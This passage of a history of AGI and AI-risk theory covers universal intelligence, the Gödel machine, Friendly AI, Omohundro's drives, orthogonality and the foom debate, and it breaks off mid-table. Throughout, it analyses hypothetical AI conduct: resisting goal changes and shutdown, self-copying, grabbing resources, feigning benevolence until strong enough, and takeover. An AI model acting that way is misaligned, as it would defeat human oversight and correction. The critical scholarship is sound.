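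The result depends heavily on the weights. If the two environments counted equally, the specialist would win 0.5 to 0.45. Legg and Hutter could not give equal weight to infinitely many environments, so they chose weights using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. Anyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across a wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. A critic who rejects it has to choose other weights, and the toy case shows that doing so can reverse a ranking.

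The weighting also makes the measure differ from the economic sense of AGI. Most jobs are very complicated environments, so they add almost nothing to the total. If the learner in the toy case then mastered the board game, its score would rise by less than 1 percent. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K in every case. Legg and Hutter anticipated the objection that this makes the definition useless. They pointed out that mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, and do not weaken that definition to fit the available tests, even though no set of tests can rule out every regularity. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, noted that a practical test does not follow straightforwardly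 from the definition and offered a way to estimate Υ.

AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far, and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward over all possible futures. This would require unlimited computation. Goertzel and Pennachin concluded from Hutter's work that, under definitions of this kind, creating AGI is basically a problem of using time and memory efficiently. That is true, but solving that problem is nearly all the work, just as chess is only a problem of efficiency for a player who could search every possible game. AIXI is not intelligent at all by Wang's definition, because it never has to cope with limited resources.

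### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The measure applies equally to an agent that rewrites itself and to one that never changes. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for an agent that rewrites itself. He first described it in a technical report, *Gödel Machines* (2003), and later contributed a chapter on it to the 2007 volume. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves.

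The machine starts with two programs. The first deals with the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The second program searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the starting software, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life. It looks for a new piece of code together with a proof that switching to it now yields higher expected utility than leaving the software alone. When it finds both, the machine switches to the new code, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

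A machine that leaves its software alone can keep searching and may find a better rewrite later. A proof that a switch is worthwhile must therefore show that switching now is better than waiting, which is why Schmidhuber could prove that each rewrite is the best available, given the axioms and the machine's resources. The machine's proof must also account for all the later rewrites that the present one makes possible.

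His examples show how freely the machine may rewrite itself. A machine with 100 years to live might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware from the physical resources around it. It may even change its utility function, but only if the new one is better by the standard of the old one. It may also make itself less intelligent. If repeating one action forever as fast as possible would bring the most reward, it may delete most of its slower software, including the proof searcher. "Improvement" here means more expected reward, which only sometimes requires more intelligence.

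The requirement of proof has made the design hard to use. Gödel's theorems imply that any consistent system of this strength has true statements it cannot prove, so the machine must pass over some changes that would help. Limited time and memory are a more practical obstacle, because the machine also misses every improvement it cannot prove useful with the resources it has. According to *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), nobody had yet implemented a Gödel machine, and showing that all cumulative future rewrites remain beneficial is "extremely hard indeed". To handle the uncertainty of the real world, Schmidhuber added axioms about probability. This makes the proofs possible in principle, but somebody still has to write axioms that describe the environment correctly.

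*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a later system that kept the name but replaced proof with testing. The system is a program that writes code, and it edits its own code and uses experiments to check whether the new version performs better. It keeps an archive of earlier versions so that it can return to one and branch off in another direction. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that the underlying AI models stay frozen throughout, so the system rewrites only the code around them. Testing made the idea workable but lost the guarantee, since a version that does better on the tests may do worse elsewhere.

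### Autonomy, growth and power

The researchers who named AGI and the writers on risk both imagined a system that runs itself, although the formal work requires less autonomy than the 2007 preface does. Legg and Hutter define an "agent" as anything that turns a history into an action, and they allow that it could be a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. Self-modification was common in the field but optional. Voss included a form of it, the Gödel machine was built around it, and Legg and Hutter do not mention it in their measure of universal intelligence.

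The researchers differed much more on what would happen after someone builds an AGI. The most optimistic serious estimates that Goertzel and Pennachin had heard put AGI five to ten years away, and the most pessimistic put it centuries away. These estimates do not indicate how fast an AGI would grow once built. Schmidhuber's theorem does not settle the speed either, because a Gödel machine might find its first useful rewrite within a second or never find one.

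Researchers in the field also allowed for more than one such machine. The editors' project, Novamente, included a special language in which several Novamente systems would communicate, and their introduction discusses approaches in which intelligence develops through interaction among many agents. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expected any project that had the choice to prefer one larger mind.

The introduction ends by inviting readers to join a "friendly race" to create the first real artificial intelligence, but it doesn't discuss what power the winner might gain, which could be considerable. The strategic power of a machine that is merely general depends on how its abilities compare with those of its rivals and on what resources it controls, neither of which is part of the definition. Legg and Hutter call agents with very high universal intelligence "extremely powerful and general", and an agent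 close to AIXI's score would presumably also be good at outmanoeuvring rivals. But that argument applies near the theoretical maximum, which no physical machine can reach.

The two groups continued to meet and argue. Stephen Omohundro presented a paper on the drives of self-improving machines at the AGI researchers' 2008 conference, and in 2010 Goertzel publicly criticized the Singularity Institute's view of the danger.

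## 2001 to 2012: how the self-improving machine came to be described as an agent with fixed goals

Yudkowsky's 1999 definition of seed AI specified no goals. By 2012, the AI risk literature contained a detailed theory in which an advanced AI has a final goal, protects it from change, and seeks power and resources to achieve it. But the earliest of these texts described a goal that nobody can correct as a design error that programmers should avoid.

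### Friendly AI and goals that can be mistaken

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposed a goal system meant to keep a seed AI "Friendly", or good for people, however intelligent it became. Yudkowsky's default scenario was a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and gains, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He compared planning for this case to building a toll bridge, where a cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic but a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much. A reader can accept the scenario as a safety margin without accepting it as a forecast, though Yudkowsky also thought it the most likely outcome.

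Yudkowsky held that "any real-world AI will employ goal-oriented cognition". Such an AI has a picture of the world as it is and another of the world as it should be, and it picks actions that it predicts will lead from the first to the second. A thermostat steers a room towards 73 degrees without any such pictures, so it shows only goal-oriented behavior. To support the claim, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that always chooses the first option in alphabetical order. Its actions would cancel one another out, and if it could modify itself it would soon wreck itself. This is a good argument against choosing arbitrarily, but it doesn't rule out other designs, such as a program that answers each question well and then stops, which would not wreck itself either.

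The design separates supergoals, which the AI values for their own sake, from subgoals, which it values only as means. The AI calculates a subgoal's value from its predictions about what the subgoal will lead to. If an action is worth 14.81 more than its alternative, an event with an 83 percent chance of leading to that action is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. The value changes when the prediction does, so the AI has no reason to keep pursuing a subgoal that no longer serves its purpose.

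A supergoal has no such link to anything else. Suppose an AI has three supergoals and its programmers want to delete one. The AI predicts that it will later work on all three if it refuses and only two if it agrees. Refusing serves its present goals better, so it will resist. Yudkowsky thought this would happen only if the AI treated its supergoals as correct by definition. He proposed that it instead treat them as hypotheses about what Friendliness is. A programmer's correction would then be evidence, and an AI that cared about the right answer would welcome it. He warned that giving the goals adjustable weights would not be enough, because the AI would probably end up pursuing whatever events adjusted the weights.

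The same document contains an early version of the argument that different goals lead to similar behavior. Yudkowsky called some subgoals "convergent" because they serve many different supergoals. One is to have a capable entity with the AI's goals exist in the future. The AI's own survival is a simple way to ensure this, but a stranger from the star Aldebaran with the same goals would do just as well. An AI whose goal can be achieved once and for all no longer needs to survive after achieving it. He listed preserving the current supergoals and turning human bodies into computing hardware among the convergent subgoals to avoid. He did not consider them "a killer problem", since a convergent subgoal cannot override a Friendly supergoal.

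His example of a disaster was an AI that dismantles the solar system to build a computer for solving the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory. He wrote that giving an AI that problem as its only supergoal would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". If an AI with better goals lacked the foresight to avoid similar blunders, he expected it to make many harmless ones in the laboratory first.

### Bostrom's paperclips and the true friend

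Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the best-known example of a machine with a fixed goal. He described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which resists "with all its might" any attempt to alter that goal. A well-meaning team could build it by making a mistake in its goal system, and it would turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

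Bostrom also saw an advantage in this resistance to change. He argued that a superintelligence that starts with a friendly top goal will not deliberately get rid of it, because an agent judges its options by its current goals, and replacing its top goal will generally make that goal harder to achieve. He compared this to friendship, since a "friend" who seeks to become someone who wants to hurt you is not your friend. He added that the argument may not apply to people, who often have no identifiable top goal, but that it does apply to a machine with a "definite, declarative goal-structure". He took this as a good reason to build a superintelligence that way.

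Designers might therefore choose goal stability for safety, but it preserves a bad goal as reliably as a good one. Yudkowsky's revisable goals would allow correction only if programmers could first get the AI to care about the right answer.

### Intelligence as optimization

Yudkowsky was meanwhile changing his vocabulary. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he remarked that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate than "Artificial Intelligence". An optimization process steers events towards a small set of outcomes among many possible ones. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes all human minds as occupying a tiny part of the space of possible minds, which is itself part of a larger space of optimization processes. The larger space includes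 natural selection, because evolution produces complex machinery without thinking.

Yudkowsky used the covers of old science fiction magazines to warn against predicting an AI's behavior by imagining oneself in its place. The covers showed giant insects carrying off women, as if any creature would find women attractive. Advanced aliens could perhaps re-engineer their own tastes, but Yudkowsky argued that an insect that likes hard shells would not want to change that preference.

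In blog posts in late 2008, Yudkowsky turned the idea into a measure. First rank every possible outcome by how much the system prefers it. Then take the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one it achieved:

optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

If a system achieves the 1,000th best of a million possible outcomes, only one outcome in a thousand is at least as good, which comes to about 10 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to achieve such highly ranked outcomes in many unrelated domains without using much time or computing power.

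The formula gives no number until someone supplies the ranking. If the ranking is reversed, the same outcome scores about 0.001 bits. Accepting this definition means describing an intelligent system as preferring some outcomes to others, which makes it easy to think of general intelligence as having a target of its own. Legg and Hutter's measure also needs a target, but the environment supplies it through rewards.

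A system with a high score is effective at producing certain outcomes, but it takes a separate argument to show that the system contains a goal it would defend, because the ranking used to score it may be somebody else's. A route planner scores well by the driver's ranking of routes, but it does nothing to keep the car on the road once the driver gives up the trip. Natural selection also scores well without having any plans to protect.

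The term AGI did not yet imply that a system would defend its goals. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky used it in roughly the research-program sense. They wrote that existing AI lacked the generality that lets people learn to build both hives and dams, while bees build only hives and beavers only dams.

### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-improvement would turn a system of any design into an agent that protects its goals. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he called the resulting tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a short talk based on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he told AGI researchers that the argument applied to almost every sufficiently powerful AI, including all the systems they had discussed at their conference.

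His example was a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers are very careful, it will resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. Nobody has to give it a desire to survive, because it can't play chess if it is switched off.

Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal. He argued that such a system has a strong reason to improve its own software, because it will then perform better at everything it does afterward. But a modification that subtly changed its goals could do equally lasting damage. The system will therefore study itself closely before changing anything, and will make its goals explicit so that later versions continue to serve them. The natural way to express those goals is a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. The system will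 then protect that function, keep itself running, and acquire space, energy and matter, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of these resources.

He thought forbidding self-improvement would not help much. A system that could not edit its own code might build another program to do the forbidden work, because an intelligent machine treats a barrier as a problem to solve.

He allowed for some exceptions. An agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals and let its rivals see this, to deter attacks. The wording of the goal also matters a lot. If the chess robot's goal is to maximize the number in its register of games won, it can increase the number directly and stop playing.

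Omohundro's argument depends heavily on its opening definition. An ordinary chess program searches through chess moves for the best one in the current position, and nothing in that search represents the power cord. It would resist a shutdown only if its goal extended beyond the current game and its plans could include actions outside the board. Omohundro explains how a system with such goals and plans might develop, but he does not show that every useful AI is like this.

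### From exploitable choices to a utility function

The mathematical support for Omohundro's argument comes from economics. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $10 for each move to a city it prefers. Starting in Chicago, it pays to go to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, where it is $30 poorer. The expected utility theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann, shows that an agent whose preferences obey certain rules of consistency behaves as if it were maximizing the average value of some utility function. Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would look for every such flaw in itself, including those no competitor had yet exploited, and remove them, so that its behavior would approach that of the rational agent in economic theory.

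He included the important condition that removing a flaw must not be "too expensive". In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) considered the parallel case of incoherent beliefs, which allow a clever bookmaker to arrange bets that an agent is certain to lose. Bostrom concluded that this gives no strong general reason to remove all incoherence. An agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little and saves itself the effort of correcting its beliefs. Similarly, the traveller could refuse to pay for a fourth move.

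The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different difficulty in 2023. The theorem assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Consider an agent that cannot rank a job in Memphis against one in New York, even if the Memphis job comes with a $10 bonus. It might trade the Memphis job with the bonus for the New York job, then trade that for the Memphis job without the bonus, and end up $10 worse off. It can avoid this loss, while keeping its incomplete preferences, by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Defenders of the coherence argument reply that an agent following this rule may gradually settle into complete preferences as it makes more choices. That might happen in some sequences of choices, but the threat of exploitation does not make it inevitable.

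Even a fully coherent agent need not have the drives Omohundro predicted. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that any behavior maximizes some utility function, provided the function can rank entire histories of the world. The agent that circles endlessly between three cities maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the history in which it does exactly that and 0 to all others. Such an agent has no use for a larger share of the planet's energy. A utility function leads to the dangerous drives only if it ranks future states of the world in a way that makes extra resources useful. A company might well train an AI to pursue a goal of that kind, such as profit, but this is an assumption about what people will build and does not follow from the theorem.

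### The Gandhi pill

Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it. In their 2010 paper for the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky and colleagues concluded from this example that most utility functions should be stable when an AI examines and rewrites itself, "provided that the AI can correctly project the result of its own self-modifications". Programmers therefore need to find, among the many possible minds, one that prefers to be Friendly, rather than add a conscience that restrains an AI against its own preferences.

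The argument is sound for an agent that judges every change by its present goals. *Preference stability* applies the argument to an AI that always does whatever it expects will produce the most paperclips, and such an AI would by definition refuse to stop caring about paperclips. People are less consistent. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake, although they may not like children at the time.

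The pill example also covers only changes that an agent makes knowingly. Yudkowsky and colleagues noted that an AI might have to make a million changes to its code in a row without a single catastrophe. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining its goals by accident, the AI would have only about a 37 percent chance of getting through them all. They hoped that programmers could do much better, because running code is almost perfectly predictable. An engineer who inspects Deep Blue cannot prove that it will beat the world chess champion, but can see that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. This hope depends on a design that people can inspect and understand, as in the seed AI of 1999.

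### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Bostrom gave these ideas their standard form in 2012. His *orthogonality thesis* is that how intelligent a mind is places almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, so a brilliant machine and a dull one could both have nearly any goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a search for good plans can serve any purpose. The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action, but does not depend on it. Bostrom borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who does not care at all about pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he can still be an excellent planner.

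*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* objects that arguments of this sort misuse the word "intelligence". One of its targets is the story of an AI that is supposed to make people happy and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. On Bostrom's definition, such a machine could still be highly intelligent, though that can seem odd, because it might understand exactly what its designers meant and have no goal of doing it. People can reserve the word "intelligence" for minds with better judgement, but that doesn't make a machine that plans brilliantly towards a bad goal any less dangerous.

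Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible. It allows minor exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* argues for a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as theoretical constructions such as AIXI and as physical machines. Neither version gives the probability that a real project will build such an agent. Bostrom noted that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give an AI any particular goal, although he thought that counting the decimals of pi would probably be technically easier to specify than human welfare.

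Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that certain intermediate aims would help with many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, and most people have good reason to file their tax returns without having a drive to do it. He discussed five such aims and named exceptions to each.

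| Intermediate aim | Why it usually helps | When the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The agent can keep working towards its goal | A copy can do the work equally well |
| Keeping the same final goals | Its future self will pursue what it values now | Others reward it for changing its goals, or storing them in full costs too much |
| Better reasoning and knowledge | It makes better decisions | It has reliable expert advice, or learning costs more than it gains |
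| Better technology | It gets more from the same materials | It has no use for the technology, or development costs too much |
| More resources | They can serve almost any goal | Rivals already hold them, or it cannot acquire them cheaply |

An agent with a modest goal might still use more resources than the goal seems to require. Bostrom imagined an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there really were 32, and then check again. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would continue as long as checking had no significant downside for its goal and no other action was more useful.

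The case for unlimited expansion is clearest for a superintelligence without rivals. Bostrom acknowledged that other powerful agents, if they existed, would complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understood. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, had already argued that an AI that might lose a conflict has less reason to start one, because it must compare fighting with cooperating. If it values total control at 100, a peaceful share at 60 and defeat at 0, fighting is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above 60 percent. A desire for resources leads an AI to attack when it is strong enough, or when people offer it little in return for cooperating. Whether a single machine could become that strong was a separate dispute, about how fast such a machine would grow and how many systems would compete with it.

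### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

In an October 2010 blog essay, Ben Goertzel, co-editor of the 2007 AGI volume, challenged the inference from what minds are possible to what minds are probable. He used the name "Scary Idea" for the Singularity Institute's view that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very likely end the human race. He said he had not found a careful written argument for this view, so he pieced one together from the institute's writings and conversations with its supporters.

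He accepted that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably care nothing for people, but he argued that engineers would design an AGI for particular purposes and could teach it human values as it grew. He doubted that those values were so fragile that an approximate copy would lead to disaster. He also doubted that anyone could prove a real AGI safe, and thought researchers would learn more about the ethics of AGI by experimenting with early systems than by trying to settle the theory first.

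The institute's 2010 paper replies to each of his main points. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that human values are hard to teach because they are extremely complicated and people cannot discover them by introspection. They also argued that experiments could mislead, because an unsafe AI might "actively mimic safe benevolence" until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected small errors to give warning of large ones, at least where the AI meant well, but that expectation is much less reassuring if an AI might be deceptive.

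Goertzel was right that the probability of disaster can't be inferred from the size of the space of minds, because it depends on how people choose from that space. The reply about deception is a strong argument against trusting a very capable system on the basis of its good behavior in tests. But Goertzel mainly had in mind experiments on early systems that cannot yet plan a deception, and the reply is much weaker against those. Neither side could know in 2010 how much the lessons from weak systems would still apply to strong ones.

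### Tools that answer but do not act

In 2001 Yudkowsky advised programmers to "build minds, not tools". In 2003 Bostrom wrote that a general superintelligence could make its own plans, and so might be better thought of as an autonomous agent than as a "mere tool". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned this assumption in May 2012, in a long critique of the Singularity Institute.

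Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can, then displays the result and leaves the driver to decide. He proposed that a much more general AI could work the same way. It would calculate which action best serves some purpose, then present the action, its likely consequences and the alternatives in a form the user could understand. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the action. Karnofsky thought the Singularity Institute had neglected this distinction, and that people could use powerful tools to study the dangers of agents before building any.

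Yudkowsky replied the following month that most of the difficulty is in producing the summary for the user. A driver can judge a route at a glance because everyone knows what makes a route good. A plan to cure a disease or reform an economy might have millions of consequences, and the AI would have to choose which ones to mention. To choose well, it would need to know what people care about, which is a large part of the Friendly AI problem. He also denied that tools were the obvious solution, because leading AI researchers who had considered the dangers had not proposed them.

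This is a good reason not to assume that a tool is safe. A person who follows advice without understanding its consequences may do as much damage as a machine acting alone. But this does not show that the tool would resist correction or seek resources for itself, the behaviors Omohundro and Bostrom had tried to explain. Someone who disliked a tool's plan could decline to carry it out, but might not be able to stop the paperclip maximizer from carrying out its own.

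The larger weakness of Karnofsky's proposal is that a tool and an agent can share almost all of their code. Once a program can find the best action, its owner can add a few lines that carry it out, and a business that wants faster results has an incentive to do so. Whether advanced AI consists of tools or agents therefore depends partly on what people choose to build. Eric Drexler later took up this question in his account of AI as a collection of services.

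## 2008 to 2013: whether one machine or a whole economy improves itself

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, agreed with Yudkowsky that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its effects would be almost unprecedented, and that somebody should be working out how to make it friendly. But he gave less than a 1 percent chance to a single hand-coded AI going "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky's figure was over 10 percent.

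Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this question in 2008 on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts and some later ones. "Foom" is slang for a very fast rise in an AI's ability. Yudkowsky expected the rise to be fast, taking weeks or hours rather than years, and local, leaving one AI far smarter than anything else. Hanson found the speed hardest to believe, although Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to the speed and Hanson to the locality. Hanson thought the two were connected, because an AI that doubles its ability every hour can finish before any other team has time to react.

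### Growth that has jumped before

Hanson drew his evidence from economic history. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he had already described the past as a series of periods of exponential growth, each with its own doubling time. By 2008 he counted perhaps four jumps between periods: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. His IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* adds that each jump took much less time than the previous economy had needed to double. The jump to farming took a few millennia and the jump to industry a few centuries.

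If the pattern continues, another jump is due within about a century. Hanson estimated that it would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to a month, compared with about every 15 years today. An economy that doubles every month is 4,096 times as large after a year. But this growth did not have to come from one machine. Hanson thought the most likely cause was "ems", software copies of scanned human brains, which employers could produce in huge numbers.

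Four jumps are not many to extrapolate from, and choosing which events count is a matter of judgment. A commenter on *the weak inside view*, one of Yudkowsky's posts in the debate, objected that anyone who looked closely would find many more, such as the evolution of multicellular life. Hanson answered that his events mark changes in the growth rate, which most inventions do not. He still put the chance that the next change would break the pattern at between a quarter and a half.

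Yudkowsky asked why the pattern should hold. House prices, for example, rose for a long time and then fell, though houses themselves changed little. The speed of past growth depended on human brains, which hardly changed, and he saw no reason to extend the same curve to minds that run a million times as fast. This is a good reason to distrust Hanson's doubling time, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. Yudkowsky said his own method could support only loose conclusions, such as "things should speed up here".

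### Engelbart, New York and Cyc

Hanson also considered a small team that had tried something like self-improvement. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. If this kind of head start could let a small group overtake the rest of the world, Engelbart's team should have had a chance, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

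Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's work did too little to improve the ability that produced it. The team had better tools but the same brains. So Engelbart's failure is evidence about people with better tools, but much weaker evidence about a machine that can redesign the part of itself that thinks.

In 2010 Hanson restated his view by comparing minds to cities. One analysis valued the land in and around New York at $28 trillion in 2006, and most of that value came from people wanting to be near the other people there. Anyone with a theory of how to design a much better city could make trillions, spend them on improving the theory, and pull further ahead. Hanson argued that nobody worries about this because cities work well through "getting lots of details right", and no single theory supplies all the details. He thought minds were similar, with many parts that depend on one another and improve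 gradually.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much an AI needs to know. After Eurisko, Douglas Lenat concluded that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He started Cyc, a project to enter a vast store of common-sense facts by hand. Hanson found this reasonable, and saw that if design matters less than knowledge, a breakthrough in design is less likely to set off runaway self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He argued that if someone replaced every English name in it with a random symbol, almost nothing it supposedly knew would remain. Language models later gained broad knowledge by training on enormous amounts of text, which supports Hanson's view that knowledge is important, but also Yudkowsky's view that typing it in was futile.

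### When the thing that improves is the improver

Yudkowsky's main argument extended his 2002 distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. An AI that understands its own design could improve its own ability to make improvements, which natural selection and human culture had hardly ever done.

His analogy was a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. If the wheelbarrow starts one metre along a path and moves at a constant one metre a minute, it is 11 metres along after ten minutes. If its speed in metres per minute instead always equals its distance along the path in metres, it is about 22 kilometres along after ten minutes. The wheelbarrow gets further in the second case because its progress adds to its speed, although the path is equally hard in both.

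Hanson tested this against history. If changes to the improver matter most, the biggest accelerations in growth should coincide with them, and Yudkowsky had named sex, writing and science as examples of such changes. But farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates about as much as the arrival of humans did, and it is implausible that writing caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Yudkowsky answered that he had not meant his theory to be used for predictions of that kind, because too many steps separate a better process of improvement from a larger population. This may be true, but then economic history provides little support for the theory.

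Hanson also distrusted models of explosive growth because they are so easy to construct. During the dot-com boom, many business plans had "hockey-stick" forecasts, in which sales start slowly and then soar, and there was always a story to explain why. Very few million-dollar investments ever return billions. Yudkowsky accepted that the vast majority of AIs would not take off either, but he pointed out that Microsoft and Google had, so no general law forbids such growth.

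His best evidence was human evolution. If each gain in intelligence were much harder than the last, each step should have taken evolution longer than the one before. But getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Hanson objected that the fourfold difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns.

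In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) improved the argument by considering the brain's energy use, which is about 20 percent of the body's total. Suppose a mutation allows a brain to do the same work with less energy. If more thinking brought little benefit, or more neurons brought little extra thinking, the best response would be a smaller brain and more energy for something else, such as the immune system. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so the benefits of a larger brain must have outweighed the extra energy it needed.

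This is reasonable evidence that returns were still substantial along that stretch of evolution. It does not show how large they were, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, and it comes from a single line of descent. The gap between humans and chimpanzees may instead come from a one-time gain, the ability to accumulate knowledge and pass it on, which need not be followed by others like it.

### What leaks and what stays put

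A fast-growing group takes over only if others can't copy it. Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the winner of a competition gets ahead. The gap is wider when early wins make later ones easier, or when the quality of a design depends on a few crucial choices. Shared standards and information leaks narrow it. The first form of life on Earth apparently left no trace of any competitor. Farming and industry had much less lopsided results, which Hanson attributed mainly to information having become easier to copy. He expected the next jump to be worldwide too, unless AI projects shared as little with one another as humans and chimpanzees do.

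Yudkowsky later explained the difference in much the same way. China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent, largely because China could import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees could not import human genes, so they fell further behind humans. Neither comparison settles the case of AI, because software is easier to copy than a farm, but its owner can keep it secret, and a piece of one AI may be useless inside another.

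They also disagreed about what would follow from a large lead. Yudkowsky imagined an AI with the wrong goals and sole possession of advanced nanotechnology. It could trade with everyone else, which he scored at 10 units of value to the AI, or take over the universe, which he scored at 1,000. He thought it would obviously take over. Hanson accepted that an AI which saw itself in a total war would fight, but he warned that expecting such a war can cause one. If rival developers believe that the winner will take everything, they have a reason to stop cooperating before anyone has a lead. Yudkowsky agreed that this could happen where sharing would keep the rivals level. He thought AI was different, because one project might make a discovery that gave it the option of taking over, even if everyone had shared willingly until then.

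### Fermi's pile

The 2013 paper turned the dispute into a question about returns. If an AI uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, how much does it gain, and how much more does it gain by using the added intelligence in the same way? Yudkowsky described the answer with *k*, a quantity borrowed from nuclear physics.

In a nuclear reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. On 2 December 1942, in a rackets court at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. After each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered one more pull and announced that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

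At that point k was 1.0006, and the reaction grew slowly enough to control only because some of the neutrons arrived late. A splitting uranium atom releases most of its neutrons immediately, and these are called prompt neutrons. The other 0.6 percent come later, as the fragments decay. With prompt neutrons alone, k was 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so it could not grow until the delayed ones arrived. If k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and that afternoon's 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

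So k determines whether growth sustains itself, and the time between rounds strongly affects its speed. An AI that must build a chip factory before each improvement may take decades even if k is well above 1. Yudkowsky therefore expected an AI to begin with improvements it could make quickly, by rewriting its code or renting more computers. He compared an investment that returns 100 times its cost in a year with one that returns 1.001 times its cost in an hour. If the investor can reinvest the proceeds every hour, the second returns about 6,300 times its cost in a year.

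Yudkowsky did not offer the reactor as evidence about AI. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to predict which pull of the control rod would make the pile self-sustaining, but nobody understood intelligence that well.

### The fizzle, the combustion and the explosion

In the "intelligence fizzle", one of three possible worlds Yudkowsky described, k is below 1 because an AI needs exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. Its returns therefore grow with the logarithm of its work. If it puts in 100 units of work, it gets back the natural logarithm of 100, or 4.605. If it adds this to the original 100 and tries again, the return rises to 4.650, and then to 4.651 on the next attempt. Each round adds only about a hundredth as much as the round before, so k is about 0.01.

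In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy. In the "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and the rounds are short. The table shows how an initial gain of 100 units carries through later rounds. It uses 1.05 as an example of a k slightly above 1, and the last row uses 2.3, roughly the value in a nuclear weapon.

| Case | k | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
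|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
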